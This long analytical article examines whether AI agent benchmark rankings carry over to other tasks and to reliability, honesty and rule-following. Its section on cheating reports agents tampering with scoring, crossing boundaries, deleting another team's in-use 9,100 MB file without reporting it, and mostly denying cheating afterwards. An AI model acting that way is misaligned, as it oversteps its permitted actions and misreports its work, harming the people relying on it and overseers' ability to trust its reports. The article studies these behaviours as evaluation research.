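A grader can change the order of two agents only if its error rates differ between them, but a small difference can be enough. The experts put Claude at 33.9% and GPT-4o at 32.8%. If the judge rejected 18% of each agent's successes but passed 18% of Claude's failures and 20% of GPT-4o's, it would score Claude at 39.7% and GPT-4o at 40.3%. The judge and the agent it ranked higher both come from OpenAI, but one reversal between two agents this close isn't enough to show that the judge favors its own vendor.

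Expert verdicts on some of the attempts can help correct the automatic grader's verdicts on the rest. Huang trained a simple model to predict the experts' verdict from the automatic grader's verdict and the kind of task. On attempts the model hadn't seen, the corrected average for the AI judge was 27.8%, the same as the experts' average. The correction also reduced the error for each of the four agents when Huang left that agent out of the training data. This is some evidence that the correction can work for an unfamiliar agent, though all four agents did the same kinds of web task.

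## Does a high rank carry over to tasks the benchmark did not contain?

A benchmark with sound tasks and grading still doesn't include a buyer's own tasks. An insurer that picks the leader of a customer-service test assumes that the same agent would also do best on letters about claims. Researchers use "predictive validity" to mean how well agents' order on a benchmark predicts their order on other tasks. The evidence that rankings carry over is better than the problems described so far might suggest, but it is much stronger when the new tasks resemble the benchmark's and the gaps between agents are large.

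### Orders often survive when scores don't

The best-known precedent comes from image recognition. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) tested models on new photographs collected by the same method as the original benchmark. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but models that had done better on the old photographs generally did better on the new ones too. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) examined more than a hundred competitions on the site Kaggle, where entrants see a public ranking while they work and the final ranking is based on separate data. It found little evidence that entrants had substantially overfitted to the public data.

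For AI agents, the broadest evidence of this kind is in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026), which covers Terminal-Bench 2.0 and seven of HAL's benchmarks. Ndzomga wanted to know whether a small selection of tasks would put agents in the same order as the whole benchmark. He set some agents aside, chose tasks by looking only at the other agents' results, and used those tasks to predict the full scores and ranks of the agents he had set aside. He did this in five ways:

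| Agents set aside | Rank correlation | R² for scores |
|---|---|---|
| One at a time, among agents with the same scaffold | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| One at a time, among all agents | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| All agents with a particular scaffold | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| Each new agent, using only earlier ones | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| A random fifth of the agents | 0.90 | 0.54 |

R² measures how well the selected tasks predict the actual scores. It is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than guessing the average. When the scaffold was new, scores became much harder to predict, but the order of the agents was almost as easy to predict as before. On Online-Mind2Web, R² fell below zero for new scaffolds while the rank correlation stayed above 0.90. A new scaffold can shift or stretch all the scores without changing which agent is ahead.

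These correlations are somewhat optimistic, because each comes from the task-selection method that worked best on that benchmark. The averages over all the methods were 0.85 to 0.91. The best method overall kept only the tasks that earlier agents had solved in 30% to 70% of their attempts, since a task that every agent solves or every agent fails can't help rank them. On Terminal-Bench, where 51 of the 101 agents arrived after the launch, this method ranked newcomers with a correlation of 0.975. Using only the hardest tasks gave a much lower average correlation of 0.64 across the benchmarks.

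A more serious limitation for a buyer is that the full benchmark includes the selected tasks, so the two rankings would agree to some extent even if they measured nothing. If every result on Terminal-Bench were a coin toss, a score on 39 of its 89 tasks would still have a correlation of about √(39/89), or 0.66, with the score on all 89. The actual agreement was far higher, but while the study shows that an order holds for new agents and new scaffolds, it doesn't show whether it holds for new tasks.

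*Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026) comes closer to testing this because it used much smaller samples. It compared repeated test runs of an agent that its developers kept changing. Rankings based on 30 random tasks, about 6% of the benchmark, had a correlation of 0.76 with the full results. Those 30 tasks also counted toward the full results, but that overlap alone would produce a correlation of only about 0.24. With 10 tasks, the correlation was 0.56. When software chose each task based on earlier results, 30 tasks gave a correlation of 0.88. So a ranking can carry over well to more tasks from the same source, provided the sample isn't tiny.

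### Agreement between different benchmarks

A firm's work usually differs from a benchmark more than the benchmark's parts differ from each other, so comparing separate benchmarks is a harder and more relevant test than comparing parts of one. Epoch AI compared 15 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two math tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories, so a model that is ahead in math is usually ahead in coding too.

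Such broad agreement suggests that the scores share a common factor. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks for one with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that accounts for the most variation between models. That sum accounted for about half of the variation, and its weights were all positive and fairly even. Epoch AI calls this sum general capability.

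Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, tested whether general capability predicts results on a benchmark not used to estimate it. The data were 96 model configurations from the July 2026 Artificial Analysis leaderboard, all scored on the same twelve benchmarks. Zhu hid one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the average of the other eleven. For the four benchmarks that imitate professional work or multi-step tool use, this average explained 77% of the variation in scores. A summary with three factors instead of one raised the figure only to 81%.

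This is probably the best argument for following an overall ranking. A firm can expect the ranking to be informative even about a test it doesn't include. The four hidden benchmarks weren't entirely unfamiliar, though, because the other three of their kind were always among the eleven used to make the prediction.

Much of the agreement also comes from comparing old models with new ones. Epoch AI cites METR's Time Horizons benchmark, which has results for models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Almost any test would put those two in the same order. In Zhu's data, release date and model scale alone explained 46% of the variation on the four work-like benchmarks. Buyers rarely have to choose between models released several years apart.

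A standard formula shows how much this could matter. If two benchmarks have a correlation of r with each other, and correlations of a and b with release date, then

correlation among models of the same age = (r − a × b) / √((1 − a²) × (1 − b²)).

The benchmarks in Zhu's data had an average rank correlation of 0.79, and the main factor behind them had a correlation of about 0.7 with release date. As an illustration, if two benchmarks each had a correlation of 0.7 with release date, the correlation between them would fall from 0.79 to about 0.59 among models of the same age. Zhu's adjustment for date reduced the main factor's share of the common variation from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the 95% interval for this drop runs from slightly below zero to 33 percentage points.

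Models of the same age can also have different strengths. Besides general capability, Epoch AI found a second, weaker pattern in which some models were good at agent tasks but poor at vision and math. The five models that fitted this pattern best were all Claude models from 2024 and 2025, and the five that fitted it least were all from OpenAI. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which places models on a single scale of capability, also warns that one model may lead in coding and another in tasks with images.

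Epoch AI offers two explanations for the common factor. Perhaps a single underlying ability improves performance on everything, in which case a high rank should carry over to almost any task. Or perhaps the skills are separate and developers work on all the ones their customers ask for. A high rank would then carry over only to skills that developers have worked on, which may not include applying an insurer's unusual house rules. Both explanations fit the correlations. Epoch AI sees slight evidence for separate skills in the fact that Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents and its models didn't become exceptional at advanced math as a result.

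For agents specifically, Hardy and colleagues compared their results with four benchmarks outside HAL. Where an outside benchmark overlapped with one of HAL's, they removed HAL's version first, so that the same tasks wouldn't count on both sides. They measured agreement by Kendall's tau, which tends to be lower than Spearman's rho for the same data:

| Outside benchmark | Models | Tau with the plain HAL average | Tau with the adjusted estimate |
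|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 20 | 0.57 | 0.77 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 7 | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| BFCL v4, calling software functions | 7 | 0.43 | 0.71 |
| tau2-bench, customer service | 6 | 0.33 | 0.87 |

The adjusted estimate, which accounts for scaffolds and particular benchmarks, did better than the plain average in all four comparisons, and it stayed ahead when any single model was left out. But leaderboard readers usually see something like the plain average. The plain average's mean tau corresponds to a Spearman correlation of roughly 0.65, and only the comparison with SWE-bench Verified had enough models to rule out a correlation of zero.

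### A competition with hidden tasks

*Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 ASSETOPSBENCH Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which the ranking failed to carry over. The competition was based on AssetOpsBench, a benchmark for agents that help maintain industrial equipment such as chillers. From September to November 2025, teams submitted agents and saw their scores on 11 tasks, but not the tasks themselves. The organizers then ran each team's best public entry on 11 hidden tasks. Of the 149 registered teams, only 20 had an entry in the hidden test for planning and 13 in the hidden test for execution.

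Every agent in both tracks used the same model, Llama-3-70B. In the planning track, teams rewrote the prompt that divides a request among four specialist agents, but couldn't change the software that carries out the plan. In the execution track, they worked on how the software runs each step, passes on information and recovers from errors, but couldn't change the planning prompt.

| | Planning | Execution |
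|---|---|---|
| Teams | 20 | 13 |
| Different public scores | 8 | 5 |
| Average public score | 54.0 | 54.6 |
| Average hidden score | 42.7 | 53.2 |
| Rank correlation, public and hidden | 0.69 | −0.13 |

In planning, scores fell sharply on the hidden tasks, but the teams' ranking stayed mostly the same, much as it did in image recognition. Some of the drop was predictable because the organizers had picked each team's highest public score, which luck had probably raised. In execution, the average score barely changed, but the public ranking did not predict the hidden one.

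Thirteen teams are too few to support the conclusion by Patel, Shyalika and colleagues that public execution scores gave no information about hidden performance. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026), a later paper with the same lead author, treats the result as only suggestive. It reports a 95% interval for the correlation of about −0.64 to 0.45, so a moderate positive relationship is still possible. The corresponding interval for planning scores is about 0.35 to 0.87.

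The tests were also very short. With 11 tasks, each task is worth 9 percentage points, and a score near 55% has a standard error of 15 points. The public leader in execution, Smart Maintenance Crew, dropped from 72.7% to 45.5% because it solved five tasks instead of eight. Two other teams rose from five tasks to seven. Luck could account for changes of this size.

Unfamiliar tasks are a less likely explanation. Many of the hidden tasks listed by Patel, Shyalika and colleagues were close variants of the public ones, although they describe the hidden tasks as coming from new classes of equipment. For example, one public task is to identify which failures of Chiller 6 its supply-temperature sensor can detect, and the hidden version covers the same chiller and temperature sensors in general.

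Planning ranks probably held up better partly because the planning entries' scores differed more, so luck was less likely to change their order. Among the 11 teams ranked in both tracks, combined public and hidden scores ranged from 32.8 to 60.0 for planning, but only from 41.0 to 57.3 for execution. Execution ranks may also have held up less well because most execution entries added safeguards around the existing software, such as a rule to continue with partial results after an error. Such a safeguard helps only if the new tasks trigger the same error.

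The retrospective also gives a second correlation for planning, 0.62 instead of 0.69, without explaining the difference. The lower figure has a p-value of 0.04, which is what 11 teams would give, rather than the roughly 0.004 expected with 20 teams. It therefore probably covers only the 11 teams ranked in both tracks. The difference matters little in practice, since 0.62 is well within the interval for 0.69.

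A buyer who relied on the final ranking would still have faced the problem, because the ranking formula gave public scores twice the weight of hidden ones. Smart Maintenance Crew won the competition but solved only five of the 11 hidden execution tasks. The teams in fourth and sixth place each solved seven.

### A proposal to rank agents by predictive validity

In *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, published in June 2026, Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues argue that leaderboards should rank agents by how well their results hold up on other tasks, not by average score alone. It is a position paper and contains no new controlled experiments. The authors propose three tests, which they order from the mildest change to the strongest:

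1. **Held-out tasks.** Split a benchmark at random, with the same mix of tasks in each part, and compare the agents' order in the two parts.
2. **A new kind of task.** Rank the agents on all but one group of tasks, then test them on the group left out. For AssetOpsBench, this could mean ranking agents on chillers and other equipment, then testing them on hydraulic pumps.
3. **Altered wording.** Rephrase the tasks, rename the equipment, express dates differently or add irrelevant details, without changing what the agent has to do.

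New wording may not be a stronger change than new equipment, which can require different knowledge. In one study the paper cites, an agent's success rate fell from 84.1% on bearings to 42.7% on motors. However, other agents' scores might have fallen just as far, leaving the ranking unchanged.

The authors also suggest a score for each agent:

score = α × average result − β × variation in rank across the three tests − γ × spread of results across tasks.

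An agent with a slightly lower average could therefore rank first if its position is steadier. The weights α, β and γ have not been set. They would be chosen so that results on the first test best predict the order on the other two. One drawback is that the formula penalizes an agent as much for moving up on new tasks as for moving down.

More unusually, the authors state what would count against them. They promise to publish their position as refuted if a controlled experiment fails to meet these conditions:

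- The rank correlation between the original tasks and the new ones is below 0.85 on at least two of the three tests.
- In at least 10% of random splits, agents from the original top three drop out of the top five.
- Agents with higher averages also vary more on new tasks, with a correlation above 0.2.
- The top ten under the new score and the top ten by average overlap by less than 0.85, measured as the number of agents on both lists divided by the number on either.

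Setting thresholds in advance is good practice, but some of these are easy to meet. If two top-ten lists share nine agents, their overlap is 9/11, or 0.82, so a single different entry satisfies the last condition. Noise alone could satisfy the first, because two short tests may have a correlation of only 0.8 even when the agents' true order is the same on both. The first test would be more useful as a baseline. If the correlation were 0.8 between random halves and 0.5 for a new kind of equipment, the extra drop would show that the equipment matters.

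Besides the competition, the paper relies on Exgentic, a study of general-purpose agents by Bandel and colleagues (2026). Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues report that it found rank correlations of 0.32 to 0.85 between six very different benchmarks. If scores are roughly bell-shaped, a correlation of 0.85 means that two benchmarks rank about 83% of pairs of agents in the same order, and 0.32 means that they do so for about 61%, compared with 50% by chance. They accept that the existing evidence fits their position but is too limited to confirm it. All of it compares tests with other tests, not with results in real work.

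### How large a lead, on how similar a task?

The wide range in Exgentic means a firm has to work out which benchmarks resemble its own work. *AgentVQA* (2026), which tests how well models understand images in agent tasks, shows how much similarity can matter. Its ranking had a correlation of 0.67 with a general test of questions about images, 0.59 with a set of science questions and 0.44 with a test of reading charts. But its spatial-planning tasks had a correlation of 0.895, over 12 models, with the physical track of SpatialWorld, an interactive test of a similar skill. The paper highlights this pair, so the correlation between similar tests may typically be weaker.

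A high rank on one benchmark doesn't necessarily carry over to another on the same subject. *A Statistical Audit of Physical AI Benchmark Redundancy* (2026) compared 12 benchmarks of how well models understand the physical world and attributed roughly half of the agreement between them to general capability. Scores on two of them, VSI-Bench and BLINK, had a correlation of 0.002, although both test visual understanding. VSI-Bench requires spatial reasoning about video, while BLINK requires comparing several images. Among models of equal general capability, those that did better on one tended to do worse on the other. A buyer should therefore look beyond a benchmark's subject to what the agent has to do in it, including the tools, the rules and the number of steps.

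The size of the lead matters as much as the similarity. Suppose that scores on a benchmark and on a firm's own tasks are both bell-shaped and have a correlation of r. If Agent A leads Agent B on the benchmark by g standard deviations, then

chance that A is also better on the firm's tasks = Φ(r × g / √(2 × (1 − r²))),

where Φ converts a distance on the bell curve into a probability. With a standard deviation of 15 points, as in the earlier example, this gives:

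| Lead on the benchmark | Correlation 0.9 | Correlation 0.7 | Correlation 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 58% | 54% | 51% |
| 5 points | 69% | 59% | 53% |
| 15 points | 93% | 76% | 59% |
| 30 points | Over 99% | 92% | 67% |

The first column is realistic for tasks that closely match the benchmark, the second for a typical pair of different benchmarks, and the third for the least similar pair in Exgentic. For models released around the same time, a buyer should assume a lower correlation than the published ones. The chances are also accurate only if the scores are precise, and scores from a benchmark with 11 tasks aren't.

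An insurer that finds a customer-service benchmark with tools and rules like its own can reasonably drop a candidate that trails by 30 points. It should keep one that trails by 5 points, because that agent has about a three-in-ten chance of being the better choice for the insurer's letters. If the insurer has only a coding benchmark, whose scores have a correlation of 0.7 with performance on its own work, even a 15-point lead leaves about a one-in-four chance that the lower-ranked agent is better.

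## Are higher-ranked agents also more consistent, honest and careful?

A ranking that carries over to new tasks still usually orders agents by average success. The insurer also wants an agent that treats the same claim the same way each time, admits when it doesn't know something, and doesn't break rules to finish a job. Stronger agents do better on some of these qualities than on others, and a model that leads on one can do badly on another.

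### Four parts of reliability

A Princeton team, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, took its idea of reliability from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It divides reliability into four parts and measures them with twelve metrics, each running from 0 to 1:

| Part | Question | What the team measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent behave the same way when it repeats a task? | Successes and failures, the actions it takes, their order, and the resources it uses |
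| Robustness | Does it cope when conditions change? | Accuracy with faulty tools, reformatted data or reworded instructions, as a share of normal accuracy |
| Predictability | Does it know when it is likely to fail? | How well its stated confidence matches its results |
| Safety | How much harm do its failures do? | How often it breaks a rule, and how serious the breaches are |

The team tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The tests used GAIA's 165 research questions and 26 airline tasks from tau-bench. The original airline set had 50 tasks, but 24 contained errors.

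Each agent attempted every task five times. An agent that succeeds in a share p of its attempts at a task has an outcome consistency of (2p − 1)² on that task. Five successes or five failures score 1, four successes score 0.36, and three score 0.04. Agent S from the earlier example, which always solves the same 80 tasks out of 100, would score 1 overall. Agent E, which has an 80% chance on every task, would score about 0.5. An agent that always fails is also perfectly consistent, so the measure is useful only alongside accuracy.

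To test robustness, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite each instruction the way a hurried customer might type it, with abbreviations and small mistakes. They also renamed data fields, changed date formats and made tools fail. The tool-failure test was mild because the software interfered with only 20% of tool calls and retried each of those up to three times, with successive recovery chances of 30%, 50% and 70%. All three retries fail about 10% of the time, so a lasting fault reached the agent in roughly 2% of calls. That may be why 12 of the 15 agents kept at least 95% of their normal accuracy.

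For predictability, each agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100 after finishing a task. Calibration measures whether tasks rated at 80% succeed about 80% of the time. Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen success got a higher rating than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. An insurer that wants a clerk to check only the doubtful letters depends on discrimination. An agent that rates every letter at 80% and is right 80% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but the clerk can't tell which letters to check. The team's main predictability score combines both qualities:

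predictability = 1 − average of (confidence − result)²,

where the result is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.

To measure safety, an AI judge checked the record of each task for broken rules, such as a wrong refund or a skipped identity check, and rated the severity of each violation as 0.25, 0.5 or 1. The safety score is 1 minus the product of the share of tasks with a violation and the average severity of those violations. Rabanser and colleagues average the other three parts into an overall reliability score but leave safety out, because an average can hide a rare disaster.

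### How closely reliability follows accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of large gains in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability. Reliability improved moderately on tau-bench and barely on GAIA. According to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors, although they were more accurate.

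That doesn't mean that accuracy and reliability are unrelated. The tracker's scores for the 15 agents give these rank correlations with accuracy:

| Measure | Rank correlation with accuracy | Lowest and highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Overall reliability | 0.88 | 0.69 to 0.87 |
| Predictability | 0.90 | 0.43 to 0.84 |
| Discrimination (part of predictability) | 0.42 | 0.54 to 0.75 |
| Safety | 0.85 | 0.77 to 1.00 |
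| Consistency | 0.57 | 0.69 to 0.84 |
| Robustness | 0.50 | 0.84 to 0.99 |
| Robustness to reworded instructions | 0.15 | 0.76 to 0.96 |

The more accurate agents were usually more reliable overall, though the reliability scores were much closer together than the accuracy scores, which ranged from 16.7% to 80.0%. This is partly due to the scales, since the least accurate agent already had a reliability of 0.69, which left the others less room to improve on it.

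The high correlation for predictability is partly built into the score. An agent that is always 100% confident gets a predictability score equal to its accuracy, so an overconfident agent can raise its score by solving more tasks without getting better at judging when it is wrong. Discrimination doesn't have this problem, and its correlation with accuracy is much lower. The most accurate agent, at 80.0%, tied for the worst discrimination, at 0.54. A firm that let this agent choose which of its results a person should check would do hardly better than choosing at random.

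With only 15 agents, these correlations are rough. The 95% interval for the consistency correlation runs from about 0.1 to 0.8. The agents were also released over a two-year range, which inflates these correlations as it does those between benchmarks. Among the six most accurate agents, accuracy ranged from 66.5% to 80.0%, but overall reliability ranged only from 0.84 to 0.87. The rank correlation between the two was about 0.3, and the most reliable agent came fourth in accuracy.

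The link is also weaker on GAIA alone. The scores on Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for GAIA give a correlation with accuracy of 0.72 for overall reliability and 0.27 for consistency. One agent solved 25.7% of the questions and another solved 76.2%, but both had an overall reliability of 0.82:

| | Less accurate agent | More accurate agent |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 25.7% | 76.2% |
| Consistency | 0.80 | 0.76 |
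| Predictability | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| Robustness | 0.94 | 0.94 |

The first agent's reliability is not a good reason to choose it for GAIA's questions, because most of its consistent results were failures. An overall reliability score therefore can't replace accuracy either.

Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Princeton University's *Key Findings* suggests that larger models vary more between attempts because they know more ways to solve a problem. Agents tended to choose similar kinds of actions each time but in a different order. This variation matters to a firm that has to audit how an agent reached each decision, even when the result is right. It may be welcome in creative work, where Rabanser and colleagues suggest leaving it out of the score.

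An agent's profile also changes between benchmarks. Newer models became better at telling their successes from their failures on tau-bench, but not on GAIA, where some of the most recent got worse. Safety differs even more, because GAIA gives agents few chances to break a rule. Every agent followed the rules on at least 98% of GAIA tasks. The agent with the second-highest overall reliability followed them on 94% of tasks averaged over both benchmarks, so it must have broken a rule on roughly one in ten tau-bench tasks. That tau-bench rate is the relevant one for an insurer whose agent will deal with customers, and the average understates it by almost half.

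The researchers used only one scaffold for each benchmark, and another might produce a different profile. The models they tested are also older than those that lead today's rankings. The published scores include fixes for two earlier problems. An earlier version of the consistency formula gave a score of zero to any task with mixed results, and agents in the GAIA tests could find the correct answers in a file left in their workspace or in online copies of the benchmark.

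### One success in several tries, or success every time

Benchmarks that allow several attempts per task can report two very different numbers. The first, usually called pass@k, counts a task as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds. The second, pass^k, counts it only if all k succeed. If an agent succeeds with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, then

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^k,

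chance of success every time = p^k.

An agent that succeeds 95% of the time will almost certainly succeed at least once in eight tries, but it will succeed in all eight only about 66% of the time (0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66). To have a 95% chance of eight successes in a row, it would need a success rate of 99.4% per attempt.

Which score a buyer needs depends on whether something can check the agent's attempts. A programmer with good automatic tests can let an agent try four times and keep the version that passes, so pass@4, which counts the best of four attempts, is a reasonable guide. An insurer that sends each letter as soon as the agent writes it gets only one attempt, so pass@4 would make the agent look much better than the insurer's customers will find it.

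For the four tau2-bench systems that Huang compared, counting a task as solved if any of four tries succeeded gave scores 17.7 to 20.4 points higher than averaging the tries. The gain comes only from tasks that an agent solved on some tries and failed on others. The score for such a task rises by at most 75 points, from 25% to 100%, when the agent succeeded once in four tries. Each system must therefore have been inconsistent on at least about a quarter of the tasks.

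"Success every time" can mean repeated success on one task or success on each of several different tasks, and consistency helps only with the first. Agent S always solves the same 80% of tasks, while Agent E has an 80% chance of solving any task. If each attempts one randomly chosen task eight times, Agent S has an 80% chance of succeeding every time and Agent E has about a 17% chance. But both have about a 17% chance of solving all of eight different tasks chosen at random.

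### How often models guess

A model that doesn't know the answer to a factual question can say so or guess. AA-Omniscience, a test by Artificial Analysis, penalizes wrong answers and measures how often models guess. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model either gets wrong or declines to answer.

GPT-6.2 Astra, at maximum effort, guessed on 59% of those questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). It answered more questions correctly than every model except Claude Fable 5.2, and it ranked second on the firm's main index. The firm's earlier announcement of Gemini 4 Carbon's results gave rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort, and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Argon, at high effort, came sixth in the October index.

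Guessing has little effect on a model's place in the index. According to Artificial Analysis, avoiding it counts for 5% of the total, while the number of correct answers on the same test counts for 10%. If the guessing component is 100 minus the guessing rate, the 55-point difference between GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon changes the index by less than 3 points, which a model could make up by solving a few more coding tasks.

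The rate doesn't show how many wrong answers a user will see, because that also depends on how much the model knows. Suppose Model X answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and guesses on 59% of the other 40, while Model Y answers 45 correctly and guesses on 4% of the other 55:

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 60 | 45 |
| Wrong answers | About 24 | About 2 |
| Questions declined | About 16 | About 53 |
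| Share of given answers that are wrong | 28% | 5% |

Model X gives more correct answers, so it is more useful to someone who can check each one quickly. Model Y is better for an insurer that quotes policy terms to customers, provided a person can answer the questions it declines.

A low rate isn't enough by itself, because a model can achieve it by declining to answer nearly every question. In results from around September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, had the lowest rate, at 1%. Artificial Analysis listed Claude Fable 5.1 as the most accurate model at the time, with 67% correct. The firm advises that, where knowledge matters, buyers should choose a model for their particular use rather than by general performance.

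Nobody appears to have published a rank correlation between the index and guessing rates across all models. The rates above are too few to establish one, especially since they come from different announcements and effort settings, but they show that a buyer can't infer a low guessing rate from a high rank. The test measures what models can answer from memory. An agent that can look up the answer in the firm's own files has less reason to guess, so its rate on the job could be quite different.

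### How often agents cheat

An agent can also be dishonest about its work by taking a forbidden shortcut. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The test covers 20 models and 25 scenarios. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the scenarios.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) tests agents for cheating in scenarios set in 11 environments, and the agent repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, crossing a boundary, or reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

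The tracker, Faisal and the news site in InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) give these results:

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

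GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate of the 20 models, and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest. The seven lowest rates all came from models by OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models also lead the Intelligence Index. Open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot had some of the highest rates. So on this test, models with a higher capability rank broadly tended to cheat less.

Among the top agents, a higher capability rank did not mean less cheating. In November, the index ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first, GPT-6.2 Astra second, and Claude Opus 5.5 ahead of GPT-6.2 Sol, but both GPT models cheated less than either Claude model. As with guessing, there seems to be no published rank correlation between capability and cheating across the whole list.

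GPT-6.2 Astra's results on the two tests also show why no single ranking can suit every buyer. It was the best of the 20 models at staying within the rules of a task, yet it guessed on more than half of the questions it couldn't answer correctly. A firm that wants an agent to tidy up its servers would care mainly about staying within the rules, but one that wants reliable answers from memory would care mainly about the guessing, and might prefer Gemini 4 Argon even though it ranks lower on the index.

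An average over 25 scenarios can also hide a problem concentrated in a few of them. An agent that cheated in one run out of five in a single scenario, and never in the other 24, would have an average cheating rate of 0.8%. For a firm whose work resembled that scenario, the agent would be much less trustworthy than the average suggests.

Other tests produce quite different rates. The British government's AI Security Institute looked for cheating in its cybersecurity tests, where a model has to find hidden text while staying within set limits. Every model it examined tried to cheat at least sometimes. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7, over 475 runs each. Most models didn't admit to cheating when asked afterwards. The true rates may be higher, because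 the institute detected cheating with an AI monitor that can miss cases.

Each rate has a standard error of about 1.5 points, which is too large to clearly separate the three successive OpenAI models. More capable models in this group didn't cheat noticeably less. The institute concluded that cheating depends substantially on how developers train a model, "and not just raw capability", according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. That would explain how OpenAI's newest models could have such low rates on Gray Swan's test, and why two models with similar capability scores can behave so differently.

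### Will better models make these measures unnecessary?

The best argument for following the capability ranking alone is that newer and stronger models have improved on several of these measures. Rabanser and colleagues found better calibration and markedly fewer rule violations in recent models. Among Google's models, Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, compared with 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Some new models also guess less. LeMagIT's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reported in September that the model hallucinated significantly less, even though independent evaluators saw no major advance in its overall performance.

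This last case also shows the weakness of the argument. If a model can become more honest without becoming much more capable, a capability ranking won't show the improvement, and it won't show a decline either. Rabanser and colleagues suspect that calibration and safety improved because developers worked on them, although developers don't publish enough about their training to confirm it. Consistency and discrimination have improved little. A buyer who relies on rank is therefore relying on developers to have worked on the quality the job requires.

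Rabanser and colleagues consider a stronger version of the objection, that a sufficiently capable agent would be reliable by definition. An agent that never fails always gives the same result and can safely claim to be certain. They accept this for a perfect agent but argue that current agents are too far from perfect for the objection to apply.

Their own formula shows how far accuracy would have to rise. If an agent's average success rate is a, its average outcome consistency can't be lower than (2a − 1)²:

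| Average success rate | Lowest possible outcome consistency |
|---|---|
| 80% | 0.36 |
| 90% | 0.64 |
| 95% | 0.81 |
| 99% | 0.96 |

The best agent in the study was 80% accurate, and an agent with that accuracy could be almost perfectly consistent or very erratic. An agent that is 99% accurate has little room to be inconsistent. The objection may therefore be right for simple, routine tasks that agents already solve nearly every time. It is less convincing for the harder work that firms give agents as they improve, where success rates start lower. Even at 99%, two agents' remaining failures can differ greatly in severity, from typing errors to payments to the wrong person.

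## Do benchmark scores predict results in real work?

Most of the evidence on whether rankings carry over compares one test with another, but buyers care about results in real work, such as whether a project accepts the agent's code. The few studies that compare scores with such results can reveal two kinds of error. A score can be higher or lower than the agent's success rate in real work (a level error), or it can rank an agent above another that does better work (an order error).

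A large level error can leave the order intact. Suppose an agent passes a benchmark's tests on a share s of tasks, and the people who need the work accept a share q of what passes. Then

accepted work = s × q.

If q is 50% for every agent, all the scores are twice as high as they should be, but the order is right. Agent A, with the higher score, does worse in practice than Agent B only if

(q of B) / (q of A) > (s of A) / (s of B).

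If agent A scores 70% and agent B scores 65%, B produces more accepted work when people accept 54% of its passing work and 50% of A's. If B scores only 35%, people would have to accept its passing work more than twice as often as A's for B to produce more. Flaws that the tests miss can therefore easily reverse a narrow lead, but they rarely reverse a wide one.

### Would maintainers accept the code?

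SWE-bench Verified counts a problem as solved when the agent's code passes the tests. A software project's maintainers, who decide which changes to merge into its official code, also want changes that are readable, follow the project's conventions and break nothing else. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, asked maintainers to judge agents' work by that standard (METR, 2026).

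Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects took part in the study: two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest. They reviewed 296 proposed changes, or patches, by five models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The patches addressed 95 of the benchmark's 500 problems, and all the models used the same scaffold. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each patch.

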